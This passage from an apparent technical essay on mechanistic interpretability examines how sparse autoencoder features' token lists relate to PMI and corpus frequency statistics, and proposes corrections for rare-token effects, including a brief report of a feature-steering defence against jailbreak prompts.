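Their measure is demanding, however. It compares changes across the whole vocabulary, so small movements in thousands of irrelevant tokens can make two effects look different even if the same ten tokens head both lists. It also counts an equal shift in every logit, which has no effect on the probabilities. Across the three SAEs, 56% of the factual features with enough data fit none of the patterns that Hoang and colleagues define, and another 24% are too diffuse to summarise, so the results show how rare directed rays are more clearly than they show what replaces them. Layer 12 is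 also near the middle of the model, where Liu and Deng found the fewest features with coherent lists. Features closer to the output may behave more consistently because their effects pass through fewer layers.

Inconsistent effects are a particular problem for token change because it averages over contexts. If a copying feature raises a different word by 6 in each of 32 passages, each word's average rise is about 0.19. Any token that rises by 0.2 in every passage will rank above all of these words, although it has little to do with what the feature does. A list from projection is the same in every context, so it can't show the variation either.

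### What a list of tokens can't express

Even a faithful list describes a feature's effect in tokens, which often don't match words or meanings. Bloom and Lin found a feature in GPT-2 small that promotes girls' names and is especially active on the last token of a multi-token name. The tokenizer splits "Carole" into "Car" and "ole", and the feature is active on "ole" there but not on "ole" alone. A list containing "ole" would make little sense to someone who didn't know how the tokenizer splits names.

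Some effects have no token that describes them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that token lists can describe only what the vocabulary can express, and give the example of features that track a token's position in the text. If a feature makes the model write a concept over several tokens, the list might show only the first, which could also begin many other words.

One token can have several meanings. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that every sense of "bug" shares a single row of the unembedding matrix. A reader therefore can't tell from a high score for "bug" whether the feature concerns insects or software. Translations and near-synonyms have separate rows, so a list of high-scoring tokens can also make one idea look like several.

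He and colleagues train an SAE on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on the model's activations. It writes each row as a sum of a few shared directions, which they call readout features:

**w** = **m** + Σ zᵢ **r**ᵢ + error

Here **m** is the average row, **r**ᵢ is a readout feature and zᵢ is how much of it the token's row contains. Multiplying both sides by the state splits the token's logit into one contribution per readout feature. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens puts "bug" 20.37 above "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B. The readout features account for 20.43 of that and the error accounts for −0.06. The largest contributions come from readout features related to software defects.

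To test whether the contributions separate meanings more generally, they used passages containing twenty ambiguous words. For each sense of a word, they picked the eight readout features that best distinguished it in training passages, then assigned each new passage to the sense whose eight features contributed most. These assignments were correct 90% of the time in Qwen3.5-2B, with rare and common senses weighted equally, compared with 41% after they shuffled the training labels. A simple classifier using the whole state reached 96%, so the model's state already distinguishes the senses, and the distinction is lost only in the token's total score.

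The same arithmetic could split a feature's projected score for "bug" into a software part and an insect part. But He and colleagues apply it to whole states, not to the features of an ordinary SAE, so its value for labelling those features is untested. The decomposition is also imperfect. Across six models, it reproduced 72% to 81% of the differences between two logits with the right sign and an error of less than half. In one Gemma-4 model, replacing the unembedding matrix with the rebuilt version preserved the top token only a third of the time.

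### Lenses that depend on their corpus

Several methods try to improve on the logit lens by estimating from a corpus what the remaining layers would do. The tuned lens trains a linear map for each layer to bring that layer's predictions closer to the model's final ones. The Jacobian lens averages the effect of small changes over a set of texts. He et al. found that the choice of texts can determine which token such a lens ranks first.

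A Jacobian lens fitted on 100 English texts and another fitted on 100 Chinese texts often gave different top tokens when applied to the same internal states from 80 prompts. In Ministral-3-8B, the top tokens differed for 64% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the layer, compared with only 1% to 10% for two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language. In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens for 51% to 80% of the prompts. On a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave "伦敦", the Chinese name for London.

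In that case the two lenses' top tokens differed only in language, and the same readout feature contributed most to both. At the layer where this happened, the lenses shared their largest contributor on 75% of the prompts, although their top tokens differed on 51%. Some researchers have used such tokens to argue that a model works in English internally even when it reads Chinese. But He and colleagues' results show that the language of the tokens can't settle whether it does, because that language may come from the corpus used to fit the lens.

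Plain projection doesn't have this problem, since it uses no corpus. Fitting a lens doesn't necessarily improve a feature's list. When Lee and colleagues tried the tuned lens on single features, it did slightly worse than projection in all four models, probably because it was trained on whole states, which are sums of many features.

Query Lens also needs text, because a layer's Jacobian depends on its input. Lee et al. use about 33,000 tokens from the Pile and report that their lists hardly change with the sample. The lenses built by He et al. were also stable across new texts in the same language, and changed only when the language did.

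## Is a logit effect a kind of association score?

Ranking tokens by logit effect puts them in the same order as ranking them by how many times more likely the feature makes them. PMI also ranks words by a probability ratio, so a top-token list, like PMI, gives little weight to how common a word was to begin with. Unlike PMI, the list has no sampling noise, because it isn't estimated from counts.

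### From logits to a probability ratio

Let a token's logit be l before the feature acts. Softmax turns it into the probability

p = eˡ / Z

where Z is the total of eˡ over the whole vocabulary. The feature then adds w to this token's logit and other amounts to other tokens, which changes the total to Z′. The new probability is

p′ = eˡ⁺ʷ / Z′

Dividing the second by the first removes l, and taking logarithms gives

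ln(p′ / p) = w − ln(Z′ / Z)

The last term, c, is the logarithm of the average of eʷ, with each token weighted by its old probability. It is the same for every token, so sorting tokens by w gives the same order as sorting them by p′ / p.

PMI is the logarithm of a word's probability after the node, divided by its probability in general. With the feature in place of the node, the two formulas have the same form. (PMI usually uses base 2, so one unit of logit effect is 1.44 bits.)

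In the toy model, "tea" lost probability because its effect, 1, was smaller than the constant c, 1.34. PMI is zero when a pair is as frequent as chance predicts. Logit effects have no such natural zero, because adding 10 to every logit changes no probability. Bricken and colleagues shift each feature's effects so that their median is zero, but this is only a convention. The constant also varies between features and contexts, so an effect of 3 can correspond to different ratios for two features.

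### The token at the top of the list

In an invented example, a feature adds 5 to the logit of token A and 2 to the logit of token B, and doesn't change any other logits.

| Token | Logit effect | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Log ratio in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.0000001 | 0.000013 | 132 | 7.0 |
| B | 2 | 0.02 | 0.131 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| All others | 0 | 0.98 | 0.869 | 0.89 | −0.2 |

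A ranks first, but the model would write it about once in 76,000 attempts, compared with about once in eight for B. Nearly all the probability the feature shifts goes to B. "Powerful cudgels" outranked "most powerful" in the same way.

Doubling the feature's value doubles every logit effect, which squares the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds of A over B. PMI has no equivalent to this scaling, because a word either occurs or doesn't.

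| Feature's value | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.001% | 13% |
| 2 times | 0.1% | 53% |
| 3 times | 3% | 86% |
| 4 times | 44% | 55% |
| 5 times | 94% | 6% |

At five times its ordinary value, the feature makes the model write A almost every time. The list therefore gives the order the tokens' probabilities would have if the feature were strong enough, while at ordinary values that order depends largely on the base rates. In a real model, A might never become this likely, because the final normalisation stops the logits from growing indefinitely.

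### Where the base rate goes

Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg connected PMI with trained vectors in 2014, in a study of word2vec, a popular program that gives each word a vector. One of its training methods takes real pairs of a word and a neighbour and mixes in *k* times as many fake pairs, whose neighbours it draws at random according to frequency. It then adjusts the vectors until their product gives the log odds that a pair is real. Real pairs turn up at the rate P(word, neighbour) and fake ones at the rate k × P(word) × P(neighbour), so the ideal product is

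log [P(word, neighbour) / (k × P(word) × P(neighbour))] = PMI − log k

The vectors have too few dimensions to match this exactly for every pair, so word2vec in effect learns a compressed table of PMI scores.

A language model's logits are also products of two vectors, but its training aims at the probability of the next token, with no division by the base rate:

logit = log P(token | context) + constant = PMI(token, context) + log P(token) + constant

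Decoding a whole internal state includes the base rate in the score, so common tokens should do well when the context contributes little. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) decodes such states and finds that the ten most frequent tokens dominate the top predictions in early layers. It uses the tuned lens, whose training rewards guessing frequent tokens when a state holds little information. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) similarly finds that the tokens models promote across many contexts are frequent ones. A feature's effect, however, is the difference between two logits for the same token, so log P(token) cancels. Decoding a state is therefore like ranking word pairs by count, which puts "of the" first, while ranking tokens by a feature's effect is like ranking word pairs by PMI.

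The base rate even has its own place in the model's weights. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that models encode average output probabilities along a common direction of the unembedding matrix. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for the direction whose product with each token's row comes closest to the logarithm of that token's frequency. They found a good fit in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 billion to 405 billion weights. They then split the final state into an amount λ of this direction and a remainder, which gives

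P(token | context) ∝ (token's frequency)^λ × (contribution of the remainder)

If λ is 1, the logarithm of the remainder's contribution is the PMI between token and context, up to a constant. In practice λ starts high and falls as the passage provides more information. In Llama-3.1-70B it drops below zero, so the component it scales favours rare tokens.

### The same ratio in 2023

Bricken and colleagues had already used a PMI-like score to check what activates a feature. They wanted to test labels such as "Arabic script" and "DNA sequences" on millions of tokens without reading them all, so they scored each string *s* by

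log [P(s | context) / P(s)]

This is the PMI between a string and a type of text. For P(s), they multiplied the overall frequencies of the string's tokens, as if the tokens were independent. For DNA, they treated the text as random letters from A, C, G and T, each with probability 1/4. For Arabic, they used Bayes' rule, which reduces the ratio to P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens, so every string written entirely in Arabic script scores about 9.6 bits, which is again PMI's ceiling.

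They chose this score because features add to the logits and so would be expected to track log-likelihoods. Over 40 million tokens, the Arabic feature's values had a correlation of 0.74 with the score, with negative scores set to zero. The correlation between the DNA feature and a yes-or-no version of its score was 0.8.

This score also overrates rare words, as PMI does. If "CAT" made up one token in a million, its score for DNA would be 13.9 bits, because three random DNA letters spell it one time in 64. Bricken and colleagues avoided such cases by always scoring at least two tokens together, since "CAT" also occurs in other kinds of text.

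### Observation and intervention

PMI describes text people have written, while a logit effect describes what happens when something changes inside a model. "Kong" nearly always follows "Hong", so any feature that is active on "Hong" has a high PMI with "Kong", even if another feature causes the model to predict it. Conversely, Bricken and colleagues point out that a feature's large logit effects might have hardly any consequence if it is active only where other features make its promoted tokens extremely unlikely.

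Researchers could look for both cases by comparing the two scores. They would run the model on a corpus, mark every position where the feature is active and count the tokens that come next in the text. A contingency table of these counts gives each token's PMI with the feature, which they could plot against its logit effect. If a token has a high PMI and an effect near zero, some other part of the model predicts it. If a token has a large effect and a low PMI, other features may suppress it, or the corpus may be too small to test it.

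The second explanation would often apply to rare tokens. Suppose the feature in the invented example is active at 10,000 positions in a corpus of 10 million tokens, and A and B occur there at the rates in the first table. B should follow the feature about 1,310 times, against 200 expected by chance. A should follow it 0.13 times on average, so there is an 88% chance that it never does. Seeing A follow the feature ten times would take about 760 million tokens. Averaging the model's probabilities at the active positions would avoid this problem, but it would measure the model's predictions instead of what people wrote.

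Removing the feature while the model reads real text is closer to the logit effect, since both are interventions. When Bricken and colleagues removed their Arabic feature from a short passage, every token in Arabic script became less likely and the full stop became more likely. Other features therefore did not cancel the effect, at least in that passage.

### Errors that don't come from counting

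G² shows how little evidence lies behind a PMI like that of "powerful cudgels". A logit effect calculated from weights has no count behind it. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same number, however rare the token, so G² has no direct counterpart. (The observational PMI does rest on counts, so G² applies to it as usual.)

A logit effect can be calculated exactly and still be accidental. Bricken and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their random starting point, and found an Arabic feature in each. The two features were active in nearly the same places, with a correlation of 0.91, and both promoted Arabic tokens. For most other tokens, the effects were near zero, and those in one model had little relation to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues suspect interference from superposition, which makes each direction overlap slightly with the rows of unrelated tokens.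 A second model can therefore serve as a check, as a second corpus does for collocations, because an accidental entry on one model's list is unlikely to appear on the other's.

Common training methods also leave rare tokens with probabilities that are too low, according to *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026). These methods divide each adjustment by a running estimate of how large recent adjustments were. When a rare token appears, the estimate jumps, which shrinks the upward push on the token's probability. The estimate then decays over the long gap before the token appears again, which magnifies the small downward pushes during that gap. By the paper's formula, the problem shrinks as training batches get larger. It affects a token's average probability, so it doesn't necessarily distort the effect of any particular feature.

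The derivation is also weak because it treats w as a fixed amount, which is only roughly true under normalisation. Some units act mainly by changing how much normalisation rescales the state. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", which have large weights but barely affect any logit directly. About a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small's state have almost no influence on the logits, and these neurons write almost entirely to them. This lengthens the state vector, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else in it and flattens the probabilities. When they held one such neuron at its average value during repeated text, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, fell by up to 70%.

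Projection shows almost nothing for a neuron like this. A list ranked by measured probability ratios would also mislead, because flattening the distribution raises the probabilities of the least likely tokens by the largest factor. If every logit l shrinks by a tenth, the log ratio is −0.1 × l minus a constant, so the tokens with the lowest logits in that context would top the list.

### Do the lists really favour rare tokens?

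The answer depends on what counts as the normal share of rare tokens. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) explains the difference between types and tokens with the phrase "perform natural language processing in a natural way", which has eight running words but seven distinct ones, because "natural" occurs twice. In a ranking of the vocabulary, each distinct token appears once, however often it occurs in text. The thousand most frequent tokens are 2% of GPT-2's vocabulary, so a random list of fifty would contain about one of them. Chance alone would therefore produce a list made up mostly of rare tokens, so such a list isn't enough to show a bias.

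On the input side, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined features that respond to a single token at the first layer of GPT-2 small. Rare tokens are clearly under-represented among them. Tokens beyond frequency rank 10,000 make up 80% of the vocabulary but account for only 27.8% of these features. Tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 account for 66.5%, and the thousand most frequent tokens account for 5.7%, which is nearly three times their share of the vocabulary.

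Nobody seems to have published such a count for the output lists of SAE features. The closest work is on neurons. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) takes the sixteen tokens that each neuron most promotes and the sixteen it most suppresses, and summarises both lists by the tokens' corpus frequency. But in the largest models trained for the paper, only about one neuron in twelve changed the next-token logits by much, and most of those were in the last quarter of the layers. For the rest, a frequency count would describe lists that have little to do with what the neuron does.

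Differences in row length could plausibly bias the scores. A projected score is the product of the length of the feature's direction, the length of the token's row, and the cosine of the angle between them. Longer rows therefore get more extreme scores, both positive and negative. If a feature's scores follow a bell curve, as Bloom and Lin found for most features in GPT-2 small, a token must score about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean to reach the top fifty of 50,257. If its row is 20% longer than the others, its cosine only has to be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, which makes the token about five times as likely to reach the top fifty.

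Whether rare tokens have longer rows seems to vary by model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds that in GPT-2 small, tokens the model is less likely to generate tend to have longer rows. When it scaled all rows to the same length, the less interpretable tokens became less prominent in its projections. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) finds that early in OLMo-1B's training, rows get longer with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and shorter after that, which would favour tokens of intermediate frequency. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.03 between row length and frequency. Long rows may therefore partly explain why fragments such as "yip" and "sson" appear on Neuronpedia's GPT-2 lists, but this explanation may not apply to newer models.

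A fairly simple, direct test would compare every feature in an SAE with random directions, which have no meaning but use the same unembedding matrix. For each feature and random direction, the test would record the corpus frequencies of the fifty most promoted and fifty most suppressed tokens. If the features' lists contain no more rare tokens than the random ones, the matrix explains the rare tokens. An excess of rare tokens at both ends of the random lists would suggest that the lengths of the matrix's rows are responsible. If a feature has rare tokens at one end and common ones at the other, it is probably pushing predictions along the frequency direction.

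Very short vectors need separate treatment. *Backward Lens* (2024) projected the gradients that GPT-2 models receive in training. Gradients close to zero gave much the same tokens as a vector of zeros, including unclear ones such as "VIDIA", presumably because GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed vector that dominates the result when the input is tiny. Scaling the vectors up first reduced the problem.

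### Tokens the model never learned

Some vocabulary tokens hardly appear in a model's training data. Developers often build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so tokens for things like usernames can end up with almost no examples. One such token in GPT-2's vocabulary is " TheNitrome", a fragment of the username "TheNitromeFan".

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains why such tokens might move together on a feature's list. Each training step makes all the wrong tokens less likely, and these tokens are nearly always wrong, so their rows receive almost the same adjustments and end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo used this similarity to find candidates by comparing each row with the average row of tokens known to be unused. They then tested the candidates with prompts that would make the model repeat an ordinary token,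 and confirmed a candidate if its probability stayed below 1%.

| Model | Vocabulary | Suspects tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 50,257 | 999 | 49 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

Pythia has few such tokens, probably because its developers built the vocabulary from the same data they used for training. In GPT-2 Medium, the 49 confirmed tokens could nearly fill a feature's list of fifty if the feature pushed along their shared direction. Like token A, they would all have large effects and almost no chance of appearing. Bricken and colleagues leave extremely rare and unused tokens out of their plots of logit effects.

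In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found lists like this for some "dense" SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, meaning features active on more than 10% of tokens. Near the end of the model, about 40% of the dense features align with the directions that entropy neurons use, which hardly influence the logits. The tokens these features promote are typically under-trained. Removing some of these features changed the entropy of the output far more than removing random features did. For the feature with the largest effect, the change was smaller when Sun and colleagues held the normalisation fixed. The list is a by-product here, since some tokens have to come first even when all the direct effects are tiny.

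### When rare tokens are the right answer

For some units, a list of rare tokens is accurate. Stolfo and colleagues also describe "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. They found these neurons by removing neurons one at a time while holding the logits' frequency component fixed. If holding that component fixed cancelled much of a neuron's effect, the neuron worked mainly through token frequency.

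One of these neurons, in the last layer of Pythia 410M, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Suppose it adds −0.2 times the logarithm of each token's frequency to that token's logit. A token a million times rarer than another would then gain 2.8 more, and the rarest tokens in the vocabulary would top the list. A reader might dismiss the neuron as noise, although "lowers common tokens" would be a good label.

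Surprisingly, this neuron moves the model's predictions *towards* the overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model, on average, predicts these tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

Liu and colleagues argue that any component affects the model's reliance on token frequency to the extent that it writes along their frequency direction. One of their examples shows what this can look like in practice. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had to work out how many cookies each person gets at a birthday party, and it forgot to count the host. After "There are 4 friends", it gave "invited" a probability of 16% but chose a comma. When Liu and colleagues cut the frequency component to 65% of its size, "invited" came first, and the model counted the host and got the right answer. In a ranking of tokens by how much this change helps them, very rare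 tokens would come far above "invited". Yet the change that mattered was between two tokens that were both plausible already. (Over 1,536 problems the model made 14.3% fewer errors, but only two of the nine models they tried improved significantly.)

Rare tokens can also correctly indicate what a feature does when they share a property. Sun and colleagues found 114 features near the end of Gemma 2 2B for which at least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens begin with the same character. One feature's list includes " RI", " rb" and "getR". The model would seldom write any of these, but together they show that the feature concerns words beginning with R.

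Sun and colleagues' classification of dense features has no category for token frequency, and it leaves more than half of those features unexplained. Correlating each feature's logit effects with log token frequency across the whole vocabulary would show whether some of the unexplained features affect logits in the same way as Stolfo and colleagues' neurons.

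## Which corrections for frequency carry over to features?

Smoothing and discounting don't carry over easily, because they adjust counts and a logit effect isn't a count. TF-IDF, the search-engine formula that uses inverse document frequency, is easier to adapt. It multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a document by the logarithm of N / n, where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every document therefore scores zero. The equivalent for a feature's token list would lower the score of any token that nearly every feature promotes.

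### A score that compares features

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, built a score of this kind. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on Mistral-7B-Instruct and chose ten words to describe each feature. They multiply the direction of feature *c* by the unembedding row of word *w*, which gives a score s, and turn the scores into two probabilities:

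P(w | c) = eˢ / (total of eˢ over all words)

P(c | w) = eˢ / (total of eˢ over all features)

P(w | c) is high if the feature promotes this word more than it promotes other words. P(c | w) is high if this feature promotes the word more than other features do. The objective is to find the ten words with the highest total of

P(w | c) × log P(c | w)

The second factor is PMI in disguise. If all C features are equally likely in advance, each has a probability of 1/C, and

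log P(c | w) = PMI(w, c) − log C

With 65,536 features, log₂ C is 16 bits. TF-IDF is a special case. If *n* features promote a word equally and the others hardly promote it, P(c | w) is 1/n for each of the *n*, and the PMI is log(C / n), which is inverse document frequency with features in place of documents. Wu and colleagues mention the link to TF-IDF but derive their own score, because TF-IDF's assumptions about how words are distributed over documents don't hold for features.

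These formulas don't use corpus frequency. The score corrects for words that many features promote, whether those words are rare or common.

### The formula as printed

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so every term in the objective is zero or negative, and the best possible total is zero. A word can get very close to that total by having almost no probability under the feature. An invented example with three words shows the problem. The feature promotes "drizzle" more than most other features do, promotes "thing" exactly as much as every other feature does, and suppresses "tax".

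| Word | Probability of word given feature | log₂ of probability of feature given word | Term as printed | PMI | Probability × PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drizzle | 0.01 | −6 | −0.06 | 10 | 0.1 |
| thing | 0.01 | −16 | −0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| tax | 0.000001 | −20 | −0.00002 | −4 | −0.000004 |

The printed formula does put "drizzle" above "thing", as intended, but "tax" beats both.

The problem comes from a constant that the derivation drops. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the feature before seeing a word, minus the uncertainty after. Wu and colleagues leave out the starting uncertainty because it is the same whichever words they choose. Dropping it is harmless in a sum over the whole vocabulary, but in a sum over ten chosen words it is multiplied by those words' total probability, which depends on the choice. Restoring it gives P(w | c) × PMI(w, c), the last column of the table,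 which ranks "drizzle" first. This corrected score has the same form as the main term of G², the observed count times PMI.

Wu and colleagues probably didn't rank words by the printed formula, which would mostly pick words that a feature suppresses. Their labels describe what a feature responds to, and one of their lists begins with "detect", "detective" and "detected". The lists aren't conclusive, since suppressed words can share a theme too. The code would show how they ranked the words, but no public version seems to have appeared, although they promised to release it on acceptance and NeurIPS listed the paper in 2025.

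### What the test on Mistral-7B measured

Wu and colleagues compared their word lists with two kinds of activating example. They used the five text spans, of up to ten tokens each, that activate a feature most, and the same spans with words that have little influence on the feature's value masked. GPT-4o-mini summarised each list, then judged in a separate conversation whether the list fitted the summary. They counted a feature as explained if the model answered "yes" or "probably".

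| Evidence | Explained, of features active on the test text | Explained, of all features |
|---|---|---|
| Ten words from the new score | 67.4% | 67.0% |
| Top activating spans | 59.2% | 23.2% |
| Top spans with words masked | 38.8% | 15.1% |

The large gap in the last column comes mostly from coverage. Only about 39% of the features (23.2 / 59.2) were active on the 12 million tokens of test text, and a feature with no activating examples can't be explained from examples. Among features with examples, the advantage over the top spans is 8 percentage points.

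The figures also imply that the word lists succeeded for about 67% of the features that were never active. The weights may describe these features as well as they describe the others, but a lenient test would give the same result, and some of the published examples suggest that the test may have been lenient. In one, GPT-4o-mini summarised "best", "question", "contributing", "mind", "jazz", "stake", "critics", "critique", "kids" and "awareness" as "Impact of jazz music on youth and critical awareness". A language model can find a theme in many lists, so the test needed a control, such as ten words drawn at random. It also needed plain vocabulary projection as a baseline, to show what the comparison across features adds.

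Some words seem to remain in the lists despite the correction. The paper's appendix has 21 further lists, and "stake" appears in three of them, whose summaries concern music lessons, jazz and energy resources. "Composition" appears in the lists for gardening, music lessons and energy.

A steering experiment gives better evidence that the lists are useful. Wu and colleagues used them to pick 141 features related to safety, then kept those features active while the model answered jailbreak prompts, which try to trick it into giving harmful answers. The attacks' success rate fell from 81.6% to 73.2%. With safety features picked from the top activating spans it was 83.0%, and with those from the masked spans 80.6%. The word lists had explained nearly three times as many features as the top spans, though, so there were more to choose from. The effect also depended on the layer. At layer 8 of 32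 the method worked, but at layers 16 and 24 the attacks succeeded slightly more often than with no defence. (A written reminder to respond responsibly did as well as the steering, at 73.0%, and cost less in general helpfulness.)

### Do the two lists lean opposite ways?

Wu and colleagues say that existing explanations suffer from "frequency bias", which is roughly the reverse of rare-token bias. In their simple model of writing, a text has one topic that drifts slowly, and each word depends on the topic and on local wording. A text of N words then offers N chances to observe a local pattern but only one topic. They argue that activating examples will therefore show frequent phrases and hide the topics behind them.

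Their examples of top spans fit this description. One feature's list repeats the same instruction, "Provide step", five times. Another list has five variations on bringing something to the boil and reducing the heat.

So activating examples would favour frequent items, as the t score does, and token lists would favour rare ones, as PMI does. One reason to expect some contrast like this is that a common phrase can appear many times in a list drawn from running text, while a ranking of the vocabulary lists each token only once. Wu and colleagues replace the text with a fixed vocabulary, which makes repetition impossible before any normalisation.

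The parallel is loose, however. The t score favours frequent pairs because they provide more evidence, whereas activating examples are sorted by the feature's value, which can favour a rare word such as "estoppel". A list of mostly rare tokens doesn't by itself show a bias.

A repetitive list can also be accurate. A list that repeats "CSV" five times is a good description of a feature that responds to "CSV", and a list of varied words would be easier to read but less accurate. Dooms and Wilhelm give a reason to expect many such features. In three layers of GPT-2 small, they found that a public SAE reconstructs the states of frequent tokens more accurately than those of rare ones. The bias towards common patterns is therefore partly in the features themselves. Wu and colleagues accept this and say that their method changes only the explanations.

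### Five corrections on one list

Uncorrected token lists vary widely in quality. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) prints the top projected tokens for several features that are more active on a chosen topic. One list reads "midfield", "Isles", "winger", "Trafford", "Championship", all plainly about British football. Another reads "dyl", "anooga", "rongh", "ickets", "Sorceress".

A hypothetical feature for rainy weather can show how each correction would affect a fragment like "anooga". In this example, each token's probability before the feature acts equals its share of the corpus.

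| Token | Occurrences per million | Logit effect | Gain in probability (percentage points) | Effect ÷ row length | Shared direction removed | Effect above tokens of equal frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anooga | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.0005 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| drizzle | 1 | 3.5 | 0.003 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| rain | 100 | 3.0 | 0.19 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| umbrella | 5 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
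| the | 50,000 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

(The gains assume that the softmax total rises by 2%.)

**Gain in probability** is p′ − p, the probability after the feature acts minus the probability before. It ranks "anooga" last, but it ranks "the" first even though the feature barely raises its logit, much as plain counting ranks "of the" first. The closest counterpart of G² is p′ × log(p′ / p), the new probability times the log ratio. This still ranks "the" first, but reduces its score from about nine times that of "rain" to about three times. Both rankings depend on the context that supplies p, so the scores would need to be averaged over a set of passages. Listing a feature's tokens this way is a proposal. It suits someone who wants to know what the model will write more often, but it is a poor guide to the feature's theme.

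**A frequency floor** removes every token below some corpus frequency. A floor of 0.5 per million deletes only "anooga", while a floor of 2 also deletes "drizzle", the most specific word on the list. Researchers already use floors. Bricken and colleagues leave unused tokens out of their plots, and Wu and colleagues take their vocabulary from the SAE's training text. That choice may explain why their lists contain ordinary words, with or without the normalisation. The purpose of a floor here is to exclude tokens that a reader can't interpret or that the model never learned. Linguists' thresholds protect against small samples, but a floor doesn't do that here because the effect on "anooga" is exact.

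**Dividing by row length** is the right correction if rare tokens score high because their rows are long. It ranks tokens by the cosine of the angle between row and feature. The row for "anooga" is three times as long as the others here, so the token drops to fourth. *VASAE* (2026) names each feature after the vocabulary token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the feature's direction, and reports that similarity as a measure of how well the name fits. It uses the method for naming, not specifically to correct for rare tokens.

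A random direction's typical effect on a token is proportional to the row's length, so the same division also shows how unusual the feature's effect is compared with a random direction's.

**Removing a shared direction** sounds simple, but one version of it does nothing. Suppose a researcher subtracts the average row **m** from every row **w**. The new effect is

**d**·(**w** − **m**) = **d**·**w** − **d**·**m**

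and the last term is the same for every token, so the ranking stays as it was. To change the ranking, the researcher has to remove each row's own share of the direction. If **u** is the shared direction, scaled to length one, the corrected effect is

**d**·**w** − (**d**·**u**)(**w**·**u**)

In the table, the feature pushes one unit along a direction that is strong in the rows of rare tokens, and 2.5 of the 4.0 for "anooga" comes from that push. The share for "the" is negative, so the correction raises its effect. Stolfo and colleagues used a similar idea to find token frequency neurons, and applying it to SAE token lists extends their test. The correction is safer than a floor because it changes nothing if the feature doesn't push along **u**.

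**Comparison with tokens of equal frequency** makes no assumption about where a bias comes from. For each token, take a few hundred others that are about as frequent, average the feature's effect on them, and subtract:

score = effect on the token − average effect on tokens of similar frequency

Here the feature raises tokens as rare as "anooga" by 2.2 on average and tokens as rare as "drizzle" by 1.2. "Rain" ranks first because the feature hardly affects other words that are about as common. Dividing the score by the spread of effects among tokens of similar frequency would also correct for the fact that effects vary more among rare tokens.

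This comparison is also a proposal, and it needs a strict threshold. If effects follow a bell curve, one or two of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens will be more than four standard deviations above average by chance. At five standard deviations, the expected number falls to about 0.01.

Removing a shared direction or comparing tokens of equal frequency would remove a token frequency neuron's effect related to frequency and leave only a list of leftover tokens. A reader therefore needs to see how the neuron's effect varies with frequency overall, as well as the corrected list.

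Researchers can also keep the token fixed and change the feature, as Liu and Deng did when they compared features with coherent lists to matched features without them. Removing the feature with the coherent list changed the logit of its top token more than removing the matched feature did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. Because both removals act on the same token, its rarity and row length can't explain the difference. The test doesn't show whether removing the feature with the coherent list would have changed the logits of other, equally rare tokens just as much.

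### Where the corpus methods apply directly

Features can also take the place of words. A researcher can run documents through a model, note which features are active in each, and count how often two features occur together. These are ordinary counts, so they can go in a contingency table and all the usual scores apply.

The toolkit in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses normalised PMI to score how strongly pairs of features co-occur in documents, drawing on 61,521 labelled features of Llama 3.3 70B. A feature counts as present if it is active anywhere in the document. The toolkit then keeps high-scoring pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings, which filters out obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

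The developers considered using the larger of the two conditional probabilities, which is easier to understand and can capture one-way relationships. They preferred normalised PMI because conditional probability doesn't control for how common each feature is, and too many pairs scored high on it. However, normalised PMI can give one-way relationships lower scores. Suppose that ten of 1,000 documents are in Croatian and all ten contain emojis, as do thirty of the other documents. The conditional probability of emojis given Croatian is 1, but the normalised PMI is only 0.70. That would pass the toolkit's cut-off of 0.6 for real comments but fail the cut-off of 0.8 in one of its tests.

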